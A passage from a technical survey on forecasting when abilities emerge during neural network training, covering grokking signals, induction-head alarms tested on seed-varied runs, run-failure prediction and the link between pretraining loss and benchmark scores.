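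Some researchers looked for progress inside the network during the plateau. In sparse parity, a network must learn which few bits of a long input matter and determine whether an odd number of them are ones. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Barak and colleagues (2022) found a similarity measure on the weights that improved throughout training on this task, even before performance on new examples improved.

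Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a grokked network adds numbers by representing them as angles on circles and combining the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes the two progress measures that Nanda and colleagues based on this finding. The restricted loss is the test loss when only the part of the output that follows the rule remains, and the excluded loss is the training loss when that part is removed.

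Suppose the network scores each of 97 possible answers, then exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get probabilities. Memorization raises the score of the right answer on training questions and of some wrong answer on new questions. The rule raises the score of the right answer on both.

| Stage | Points from memorization | Points from the rule | Test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
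|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just memorized | 12 | 0 | about 0% | 4.57 | 0.0006 |
| Plateau | 12 | 5 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.0006 |
| Grokked | 2 | 12 | 100% | 0.0006 | 2.64 |

The ordinary training loss stays below 0.001 in all three rows. Between the first two rows, the restricted loss falls by about 90%, but test accuracy doesn't improve because a wrong answer still has the highest score. The excluded loss rises only when the network discards what it memorized.

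These measures require knowing the rule and how the network implements it, which Nanda and colleagues learned by reverse-engineering a trained network. An engineer could compute them during later runs on the same task, but not for an ability that nobody has analyzed.

### Eight tasks in six sizes of transformer

Billa tested signals that don't depend on knowing the network's algorithm. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing, parity, addition, remainders, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which gives 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa treats the levels of one task as related and so counts about 48 independent observations.

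The models acquired 142 of the 144 abilities, the first at step 100 and the last at step 56,000. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, and training ended for the largest model before it was likely to learn this. The models learned most of the easy tasks within 2,500 steps, while addition, remainders and multiplication often took many thousands.

Billa computed RankMe, the effective rank of the activations, separately for each task. For every task and model size, it fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For remainders, it fell to about 2 at every size, which is consistent with a solution that places remainders at angles on a circle, because a circle spans two dimensions. For multiplication, the minimum rose with model size.

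The study compared RankMe with four other measures on the three hard tasks in the smallest model, where eight combinations of task and level reached 50% accuracy.

| Measure | Changed before the ability appeared | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | clear fall and recovery |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | noisy: 200 to 1,600 within 2,000 steps on one task |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | 8 of 8 | noisy |
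| Effective rank of per-example gradients | 3 of 8 (38%) | usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient | no distinct event | changed along with accuracy |

RankMe was the only measure that Billa computed at all six sizes. At the middle level of difficulty, it reached its minimum before the model learned the hard ability in all 54 combinations of task, size and random seed. Across all three levels, another table in the paper gives 89% for the models with 25 and 85 million parameters. The exceptions are probably one-digit multiplication, which those models learned by steps 900 and 500, while RankMe was still falling. Models also learned the easy tasks while RankMe was still falling, so there was often no gap to detect for those tasks.

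The 100% rate is weaker evidence for a warning signal than it appears. RankMe reached its minimum by about step 1,000 for every task, so the minimum must precede any ability that takes longer than that to learn. A warning issued at step 1,000 of every run would work equally well. The minimum also did not predict which hard task a model would learn first.

Billa also studied Pythia models. On a logical deduction task, the model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe had collapsed at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps between this recovery and the ability's appearance, which assumes that the ability appeared at the 24% score. With the 50% threshold that Billa used for the small models, the gap would be about 142,000 steps. In the 410-million-parameter model, RankMe had a similar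 minimum at the same step (6.8, against 7.8 in the larger model), but accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. An alarm based on this collapse would therefore have been a false alarm for the smaller model, since only the larger one acquired the ability.

Billa also tried to test causation by freezing one layer of a small model while RankMe fell. In one run, the model learned addition 8,000 steps sooner when the input layer was frozen, but with another seed, freezing that layer delayed learning. Billa concludes that the experiment is not reliable evidence of a cause.

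### The local learning coefficient, stage by stage

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a small transformer on language data, to divide training into stages. Billa reports that the transitions coincided with changes in the model's behaviour. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which scores forecasts of when abilities appear, describes this method as detecting stages retrospectively. Billa also cites a 2026 analysis by Cullen and colleagues, in which the coefficient tracked the transitions of grokking without predicting them.

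Billa's measurements also show no early warning from the coefficient, but they are hard to interpret. In the text, the estimate peaks around step 400 and then declines continuously, while in a figure caption it rises together with accuracy. Billa measured only the smallest model and used a strong pull towards the checkpoint (γ = 10,000). In the one-parameter formula, directions where *n*βμ is far below γ add almost nothing to the estimate, so the estimate could have missed changes in the flatter directions.

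A signal with no lead could still help a researcher divide a finished run into stages or decide which checkpoints to examine.

### Internal features that form before the loss drops

Naidu and colleagues looked for the parts of an ability rather than a summary of the whole network. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and breadth-first search of a graph, for a total of 18,544 runs. In six of the tasks, the best validation loss for a given amount of computing barely improved over a wide range and then dropped rapidly. Individual runs followed the same pattern. Memorization does not explain these plateaus, because no model saw its training data more than once. All-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced them either, because the loss is a smooth metric.

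The usual algorithm for adding two binary numbers computes a carry bit at each position. Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read such bits from a network's activations, and compared them with probes on networks with random weights. Probes on the network being trained could read several intermediate values before the loss began to drop. Naidu and colleagues call these early-learned values quiet features.

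The next step was to remove a feature and see whether accuracy fell. If the probe computes *w*·*x* + *b* from the activations *x*, the smallest change that leaves it unable to choose between 0 and 1 is

$$x^*=x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For example, with *w* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 and *x* = (2, 1), the probe's output is 10 and the squared length of *w* is 25. Subtracting 10/25 = 0.4 times *w* from *x* gives (0.8, −0.6), for which the output is zero.

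Removing the carry bit lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than removing a random direction did on 16-bit addition, and by 75 points more on 64-bit addition. Removing another quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, made no difference at 16 bits but lowered accuracy by 93 points at 32 bits and by 6 points at 64 bits. So a feature's importance can depend heavily on the length of the problem.

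These ablations are good evidence that trained networks use the features. They do not establish that a feature's early appearance triggered the drop in loss, since removing a feature from a network that already works is different from preventing it from forming. In runs with more compute, many features became harder to read again, possibly because the networks switched to other representations. A probe's reading can therefore get worse while the ability improves.

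Probes can mislead for other reasons too. Billa found that before the smallest model could copy five digits (0% exact match), a probe predicted the right token 81% of the time. If the probe's errors were independent, it would get all five tokens right about 35% of the time, so part of the gap comes from comparing a per-token score with an exact-match score. The probe also learns from examples and can do well on some easy tasks even when the network's weights are random.

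### Warnings before grokking

Several 2026 studies look for early warning of the transition in signals that researchers can measure without knowing the model's algorithm or having a probe for its parts. The size of the weights is one of the oldest candidates, but *ILDR* (2026) reports that it typically changes at or after the transition, too late to give a warning.

Xu measures whether the order of two training steps matters. From a checkpoint, Xu takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to the checkpoint and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two endpoints, divided by the product of the two step lengths measured at the checkpoint. If the gradients don't change as the weights change, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero, so the defect reflects curvature.

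Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. At that point, batch A has a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, and batch B has a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4. Training on A first moves the parameter to 0.74, and training on B first moves it to 0.72. The defect is the difference between these results divided by the product of the lengths of the first steps on A and B, or 0.02/(0.1 × 0.2) = 1. If both gradients were ten times smaller and the curvatures were the same, the defect would be 10. The defect can therefore rise just because the model has fitted its training data and its gradients have shrunk, which happens whether or not the model goes on to generalize.

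Xu tested the defect on two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions (SCAN) and tracking the depth of nested brackets (Dyck). The alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of the 15 Dyck runs, with leads of 200 to 112,000 steps.

The paper fits the lead, which is the grokking time minus the alarm time, as a power of the grokking time, with an exponent of 1.18 for SCAN (R² = 0.99). But the alarm usually came early, so the lead and the grokking time are bound to be closely related. The formula also can't predict during a run when an ability will appear, because it needs the grokking time as an input. Two SCAN runs that differed only in their random seed both raised the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

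The paper reports no false positives because none of its six control runs, which had no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training), grokked. But the false alarm rate depends on how often the alarm went off in those runs. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, which would exceed the tenfold part of the threshold.

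Xu's interventions are better evidence that curvature plays a part in grokking. Suppressing the component of the gradient outside the main directions of movement delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Perturbations meant to raise the defect had no effect on modular arithmetic, sped up grokking on Dyck and had mixed effects on SCAN. The paper reports a 32% speedup for the milder perturbation on SCAN, but its step counts (8,500, against 9,500 for the fastest ordinary run) give about 11%. On Dyck, the stronger perturbation cut the time to grokking from 2,900 steps to 1,500, while ordinary runs at the same learning rate took 2,900 to 7,500 steps depending on the seed. Suppression removes part of every update, so it does not test the effect of the defect alone.

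*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong and Truong, 2026) tracks an entropy that falls as a network's representation concentrates in fewer directions. On modular arithmetic, the entropy dropped below a fixed value before the network generalized in all ten random seeds, by an average of 1,020 steps. Mixing the representations to prevent this drop made the network generalize later, including in a comparison that matched the size of the weights. With only ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval for how often the drop comes first extends down to 69%.

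*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) includes runs that never grokked. Its dimension statistic separated them from the grokking runs 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before the transition. The average for the grokking runs crossed the critical value of 1 only when the researchers lined the runs up by the moment of grokking. Plotted against training time, it showed no clear crossing, because some runs grokked ten times later than others. The crossing therefore fails the availability condition.

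### A warning that came in every run

Yang derives a warning signal mathematically. A small add-on, which does not influence training, models the network's activations as ten clusters, all with the same precision β (a higher β means tighter clusters). At first, all the cluster centres coincide. Let σ² be the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With *K* clusters, whether the centres stay together depends on the sign of

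$$\frac{\beta}{K}\,(1-\beta\sigma^2)$$

Small separations between cluster centres shrink when the precision β is below the critical value β_c = 1/σ². Above that value they grow, and the clusters split. For σ² = 4, β_c is 0.25, so the centres stay together at β = 0.2 and separate at β = 0.3. Yang treats the ratio β/β_c as a sign that the network has become able to form concepts.

In grokking experiments with five recipes and three seeds each, the ratio passed 1 within 34 to 60 steps in all 15 runs. Twelve runs grokked, most of them thousands of steps later. The other three had no weight decay and did not grok within 50,000 steps, although their final ratio was higher than the average for any recipe that grokked. As a warning of grokking, the crossing came early enough in all 12 runs that grokked but was a false alarm in the other three.

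Weight decay accounts for the difference. The delay was about 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 and about 147,000 with 0.1, while the time of the crossing barely changed. Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when a run will grok. But the prediction comes almost entirely from the weight decay, so someone who knows the ratio still needs to know the training recipe.

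Yang also used the ratio to monitor image models trained without labels, with one seed per condition. In two altered runs, the ratio diverged from that of the normal run at epoch 2, about eight epochs before accuracy did. One ended with lower accuracy than the normal run (about 25% against 55%) and the other with higher accuracy (70%). The early change in the ratio was therefore a sign that training had changed, but not of whether accuracy would end up higher or lower.

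Yang also studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's activations into separate features. After 5% of the autoencoder's training, Yang ranked 2,048 features by purity, or how consistently each responded to one part of speech. At the end of training, the top tenth had an average purity of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth. The ranking is useful for picking out features early, but it uses part-of-speech labels, and the features belong to the autoencoder, not the language model, which was already trained.

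### Comparison with validation loss

Grokking is a favourable setting for geometric signals because the training loss is no longer informative. In ordinary language-model pretraining, a new signal has to improve on the validation loss to be useful. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) compares the two on a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories and on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

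The method takes the last *W* differences between checkpoints saved 200 steps apart, computes their singular values and finds the largest ratio between neighbouring values. A large ratio separates a few consistent directions of movement from the noise. In GPT-2, the ratio between the third and fourth singular values had an absolute correlation of 0.87 with the validation loss. The ratio between the second and third, which mattered most in the smaller model, had the weakest correlation in GPT-2. Finding the best ratio required comparing them all with the validation loss, so a new model might need a different one.

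Whether the spectral ratio or the validation loss moved first depended on the window *W*. With *W* = 10, the validation loss moved first in both models. With *W* = 20, the ratio moved first in the smaller model, but the two moved simultaneously in GPT-2. The ratio moved first in GPT-2 only with *W* = 30. The analysis also subtracted a trend fitted to the whole series of measurements, which can't be done during training. The correlation in GPT-2 changed sign during the run, from about −0.95 late in pretraining to about 0.83 after a change of dataset and −0.75 during overfitting, so no single monotone link function fits.

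The spectral ratio detected the change of dataset within 200 to 400 steps, but the validation loss also dropped immediately, from 3.29 to 3.16. Xu acknowledges that at this scale the spectral method offers no practical advantage over measuring the validation loss.

### From one task to thousands of abilities

A researcher who builds the task can repeat a run with other seeds, use the same rule to date each event, and intervene on one part of the network. These steps are enough to establish the order of events and, where an intervention works consistently, part of the cause. The interventions on curvature and entropy gave better evidence of cause than layer freezing did, but only on small networks and artificial tasks.

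A large language model learns thousands of abilities at once, mostly from text that appears only a few times in training. A signal averaged over all these abilities, like the average loss, barely changes when the model learns a rare one. Billa avoided this by computing the signal separately for each ability, but that requires a set of examples for each one. An engineer can write such a set for multiplication, but not for an ability nobody has thought of.

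Larger models may also leave less time for a warning. Billa's smallest model needed 6,500 steps to learn remainders of medium difficulty and the largest needed 3,500, while RankMe fell in about the first 1,000 steps in both. Only abilities that are hard for the model leave a useful gap between the fall in RankMe and the point where the model learns them, and someone monitoring a new model may not know which abilities those are.

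Billa also found that RankMe ranked seven benchmarks in nearly the same order in Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. So a small model can be used to predict how the signal will change in a larger one with the same architecture and data. But the two Pythia models that had nearly the same collapse on the deduction task ended with different abilities, so the signal can behave similarly at different sizes even when its relationship to the ability differs.

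## Forecasts tested against runs in which the ability never appears

A signal that changes before an ability appears is a forecast only if someone uses it during the run to predict when the ability will arrive. Researchers can score the prediction by its lead, how often the ability arrives inside the predicted interval, and how often it gives a false alarm in runs where the ability never appears. In *ILDR*, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking with each of eight random seeds, but every run grokked, so the test could not measure false alarms in runs that never grok. An alarm set for step 4,000 of every run would also have preceded grokking each time, by 200 to 1,900 steps. The signal carried some information about timing, since its leads varied about half as much as those of the fixed alarm.

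### Early signals without a full score

Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to predict grokking from the first few hundred training steps. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, 2023) trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend, and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. A map of this strength across the combinations resembled a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

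But an engineer knows the learning rate and weight decay before training starts, so a signal that only reflects these settings adds no information. The comparison also depends on when researchers stop a run. Notsawo and colleagues estimated the usual grokking time for each amount of training data and stopped training 1,000 steps after that.

Training runs often fail for no visible reason. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters learned to add modulo 10 in 90% of runs at a weight decay of 0.1 and in 27% at 0.01. The runs at each setting differed only in their seeds. Some of the failed runs might have grokked with more training, and for those, a forecast that they would learn the task would have been early rather than wrong.

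A monitor can avoid false alarms and still usually give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) covers 36 fine-tuning runs in which a model might start to misbehave well beyond its narrow training examples. The monitor raised no alarm in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. In the other 24, it went off early 4 times, late 4 times, and 16 times at the checkpoint where the misbehaviour passed the danger level. Its median lead was therefore zero, though it could still replace a test of the model's behaviour. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) describes its signal as a precursor and not a forecaster, because the time of the signal's peak did not correlate with the time of grokking.

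### Thirty runs that differ only in their random seed

The most complete test so far is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by Gunner Levi Howe. It forecasts when a model learns to copy a repeated pattern, such as predicting "Lovelace" after "Ada" when "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text. Transformers do this with two attention heads, components that let one position in a text read from earlier positions. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer uses these marks to find the word that followed the first "Ada" and copies it. Because the induction head depends on the previous-token head, the formation of the previous-token head can serve as an early warning that an induction head will form.

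An engineer can predict part of the timing before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of updates before induction heads form as

$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 574{,}000$$

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in a sequence. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Predicted and observed times, counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 for models between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same batch and sequence length, so it can't tell which of several such runs will learn first.

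Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They trained on an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances, so a model can't copy by position alone. A run counted as having the ability once copying lowered its loss by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the probability on the right token. Another 15 runs could not learn to copy. Ten of them trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the two-step copying mechanism.

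The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. The 30 ordinary runs learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and in every one the alarm went off first, a median of 975 steps earlier. Runs with earlier alarms nearly always learned to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977, 95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm never went off in the 15 blocked runs.

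Howe compared this alarm with the best possible one based on the training loss, choosing its threshold with full knowledge of the results. The loss alarm also had a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. The loss drops because the model has begun to copy, so the threshold detects the event as it happens. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms by rank correlation alone and concedes that this was a mistake, since an alarm that went off exactly when the event happened would have a perfect rank correlation and no lead.

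### Intervals and blind tests

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by predicting that the ability would arrive 975 steps later, and used split-conformal prediction to set the margin of error. This method measures the forecast's errors on a set of calibration runs and uses a high quantile of them as the margin for new runs. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the standard version uses the largest of the 15 errors. If a new run comes from the same recipe, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 16 errors, so it has a 15/16 (94%) chance of falling within the margin.

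The resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the true time in all 15 runs that Howe had held back, which is consistent with a true coverage as low as 82%. They are still a clear improvement over a constant forecast, since a single interval for every run would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30.

Howe then finalized the rule, posted it in a public repository and trained new models. The first test used a wider network and less repetition, and the interval contained the true time in all 10 runs. The second used a different artificial language, and the interval contained the true time in 9 of 10 runs. Neither test produced a false alarm, but each included only three blocked runs.

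The forecast that assumed a fixed lead of 975 steps failed when Howe varied the pace of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. At half the learning rate, the ability appears about 2,200 steps after the alarm, far outside the predicted 825 to 1,125. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time the ability took to appear, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898. The new forecast is that the ability will take 1.11 to 1.36 times as long to appear as the alarm did. This was correct in all 5 runs at another learning rate, which is compatible with a true coverage of only 55%.

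The proportional rule is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is roughly 1,400 steps, nearly as wide as the spread of the original 30 runs. The rule helps an engineer who has changed the learning rate and doesn't know the new timescale, but it is little help in predicting which of several runs with the same recipe will learn first. Howe has no explanation for the fraction.

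### A language built to trigger false alarms

The blocked runs in the first experiment were an easy test, because without repetition a previous-token head was not useful and the models never formed one. Their scores peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and reports this as a failed prediction.

In a second language, the next word also depends on the word before the current one, so a previous-token head lowers the loss even in a model that can't copy. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Ordinary text probably resembles this second language more than the first. The likely word after "York", for example, depends on whether "New" came before it.

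As a remedy, Howe had specified in advance that the alarm would go off only if the previous-token head had formed and the model showed early signs of copying at the same evaluation. Those early signs were also unreliable on their own, briefly causing false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs that learned to copy, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs learned, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

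The combination worked, but it was tested on few runs, and no false alarms in 10 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Half of the alarm also now measures the ability itself at a low level, so the engineer needs a test for copying as well as a reading of the network's internals.

### Alarms that fail when the recipe changes

The same preprint summarizes an earlier set of 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. One signal in those runs was the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. In ordinary runs, the norm rises while the network memorizes, then falls under weight decay, and grokking occurs during the fall. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes an experiment that held the norm constant by rescaling the weights after every step. The networks still grokked, but the delay grew exponentially with the value at which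 the norm was held.

The norm can therefore be used to predict when grokking will happen in ordinary runs. A forecaster that combined several signals also did well in these runs. On new seeds, it predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay before grokking, and it raised no false alarms on runs whose structure prevented them from generalizing.

Howe then tested the forecasters on runs with a changed recipe. One intervention clamped the norm, and another added a loss term that pulls together the network's representations of questions with the same answer. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe combined a clamp with a loss term based only on the fact that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. All five runs grokked, about 17 times sooner than their counterparts. Across the 466 runs, such interventions changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of 100.

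These interventions reduced the median lead of the weight norm to zero because they held the norm at values where ordinary runs never generalize. The combined forecaster, which had controlled false alarms best on ordinary runs, deteriorated the most. A simple probe of how much of the task's structure the network had represented kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms.

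The failure results from how the combined forecaster avoided false alarms. Suppose it raises an alarm only if the network represents the task's structure and the norm is in the range where earlier runs generalized. The norm requirement prevents false alarms in ordinary runs that never generalize. But if a new recipe keeps the norm outside that range, the requirement also blocks correct alarms in runs that are about to generalize. The more a forecaster relies on such context to avoid false alarms, the more likely it is to miss the ability when a developer changes the recipe.

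Howe's best remedy was to set the acceptable range for the norm from separate experiments on its effect instead of fitting it to the ordinary runs. That forecaster still had a lead time of 12,400 steps, about 53% of the delay, and missed no run. Thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction.

Some forecasts failed completely. In one set of arithmetic runs, the networks blocked from grokking showed more apparent progress than the successful ones did before grokking, and no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. A label-free probe of the network's spectrum appeared to give a lead of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs and turned out to be detecting mostly the intervention.

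### One ability with a known precursor

Howe's forecasts are the strongest evidence so far that a training signal can predict when an ability will arrive in a particular run. Howe is the sole author, trained the models on a single consumer graphics card, and has not published in a peer-reviewed venue. The public record of each rule makes it harder to adjust the rules after seeing the results, but Howe still chose and scored the tests.

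Larger models provide only partial support. In five sets of checkpoints from the Pythia models, the previous-token head was already present at about 1 billion tokens, and copying appeared at about 2 billion. Two generations of OLMo models showed the same order. But each set comes from a single run, and all five Pythia runs learned to copy at the same checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether the alarm distinguishes runs that learn early from runs that learn late. None of the runs failed to learn to copy.

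The method works only for abilities whose mechanisms researchers have already analyzed, as do the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues devised for grokking. This rules out most of the abilities that worry safety teams. A developer who trains one very large model also has no runs of the same size in which the ability was blocked. Howe suggests creating such runs by removing the training data that the ability needs, or by changing the architecture so that the ability can't form. This is feasible for small models, but a false alarm rate measured on them is useful only if it also holds for the large one.

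### Forecasting that a run will fail

Engineers more often want to know whether a run will produce a usable model at all, and for this question there are plenty of failed runs to study. Naik and colleagues trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalization. They counted a run as failed if its loss diverged or its final accuracy fell below a fixed threshold. Their forecaster used the training settings along with the loss, training accuracy, gradient signal-to-noise ratio and growth in the weight norm from the first five epochs.

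For one architecture on the CIFAR-10 images, the forecast caught 270 of 289 failures in held-out recipes and wrongly flagged about 12 of 493 good runs. The 19 misses were mostly runs that looked moderately healthy for five epochs and then stalled or collapsed. Failures made up 37% of this sample because the researchers oversampled borderline recipes. If only 5% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, about one in three flagged runs would be good.

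The gradient and weight signals improved the forecasts less than the training recipe did. When the forecaster used only the loss and accuracy curves, its average error for final accuracy on this task was about 7.5 points. Adding the gradient and weight signals cut the error by 2.6 points, while adding the recipe's four settings instead cut it by about 3.5. The recipe therefore helps predict final accuracy even when the early curves are known. The gradient and weight signals improved the forecasts in all six combinations of architecture and dataset, but in the weakest case the share of variance explained rose by only 0.005.

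The link function did not carry over between datasets. A forecaster trained on CIFAR-10 was off by an average of 31 points on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, compared with 3.8 for one trained on Fashion-MNIST. But given one run from the upper half and one from the lower half, the CIFAR-10 forecaster still ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Naik and colleagues never repeated a recipe with a new seed, so their study can't show whether early signals distinguish two runs of the same recipe, which Howe tested.

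*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) tests a forecaster on runs with and without the predicted event, using simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. These systems estimate their own future rewards, and the estimates sometimes grow without limit. The forecaster used the growth rate of the estimates between steps 5,000 and 15,000 to predict which runs a safeguard would flag by step 80,000. On seeds not used to fit it, the forecaster ranked a flagged run above an unflagged one 98% of the time for a four-legged robot and 78% for a two-legged one. The 78% figure has a confidence interval of 66% to 89%, which is too narrow because the calculation did not refit the forecaster.

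Whether to stop a run also depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) covers 2,268 small networks, and 930 of the runs were still collapsed onto a few internal directions a quarter of the way through training. Of those 930, 4.9% eventually succeeded, compared with 35.8% of the 618 runs that had collapsed and begun to recover. Stopping all 930 would have saved three quarters of their computing time but lost about 46 successful runs.

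## Pretraining loss and benchmark scores across language models

Researchers have tested validation loss on more models than any other stand-in for benchmark scores. Unlike the alarm for copying, it requires no knowledge of how a network does a task. The usual test plots each model's benchmark score against its loss. If models trained with different recipes fall on one curve, then the recipe gives no further information about the score once the loss is known, and the curve is a link function that converts loss to score for all of them.

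### Models of different sizes on one curve

Early work on emergent abilities plotted benchmark scores against model size. Du and colleagues plotted them against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training data mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese. They trained three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and scored a checkpoint on 12 tests about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models were smaller and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

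Models of different sizes largely fell on the same curve. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a described event, the correlation between loss and score across the three large models was −0.994. This leaves a scatter of √(1 − 0.994²), or 11%, of the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation were 15 points, the scatter would be about 1.6 points, so any effect of size not captured by the loss must be small, though an effect of a point or so could go undetected.

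Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with the LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, by reading losses and scores off the published plots. These models' scores also followed a single curve when plotted against loss, except that the largest model scored lower than the smaller ones at losses above 1.8, during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published plots distorted those early points.

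These results support the claim that, within one corpus, loss screens off model size and amount of text, meaning that neither improves the prediction of benchmark scores once the loss is known. The total loss predicted scores even on the Chinese tests, although only a fifth of the text was Chinese. This works as long as the model improves in both languages together, and training on a different ratio of the two could make it improve at different rates.

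On eight of the 12 tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, and the GSM8K arithmetic word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The link function is flat above that loss, so a model that scores 25% on MMLU, the expected result of guessing among four options, could have a loss of 2.3 or 2.5.

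The threshold remains under smoother metrics, but it is visible in the Brier score only when compared with guessing. On four-option questions, a model that gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and lower is better. A model that always put its whole probability on the first option would average 1.5. The measured Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, so the models may only have been learning not to be confidently wrong.

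Du and colleagues also translate the threshold into a model size. With a fixed amount of text, the loss of a model with *N* parameters is roughly

$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is the floor that no model size can get below. Suppose that α is 0.25 and the threshold lies 0.4 above the floor. The ability then appears at 0.4⁻⁴, or 39, times *N*₀. If the floor is really 0.1 higher, it appears at 123 times *N*₀, and if it is 0.1 lower, at 16 times. A small error in the loss therefore becomes a large error in the model size at which an ability should appear.

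### Why accuracy scatters around the curve

A lower validation loss is associated with a lower loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice test questions, which in turn is associated with a higher score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined the second association on 12 benchmarks and five families of open models.

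An evaluator marks a multiple-choice question as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other listed option, so the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.010 and the strongest wrong option 0.005, and later in training these become 0.040 and 0.050. The loss on the right answer has improved from 4.6 to 3.2, but the model now gets the question wrong.

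Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, that share fell to about 40%, and for accuracy it was lower still. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the relationship.

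Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this source of error. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so the shifts don't cancel out. The probabilities of the wrong options are also hard to predict from the probability of the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they tend to rise together as models grow, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

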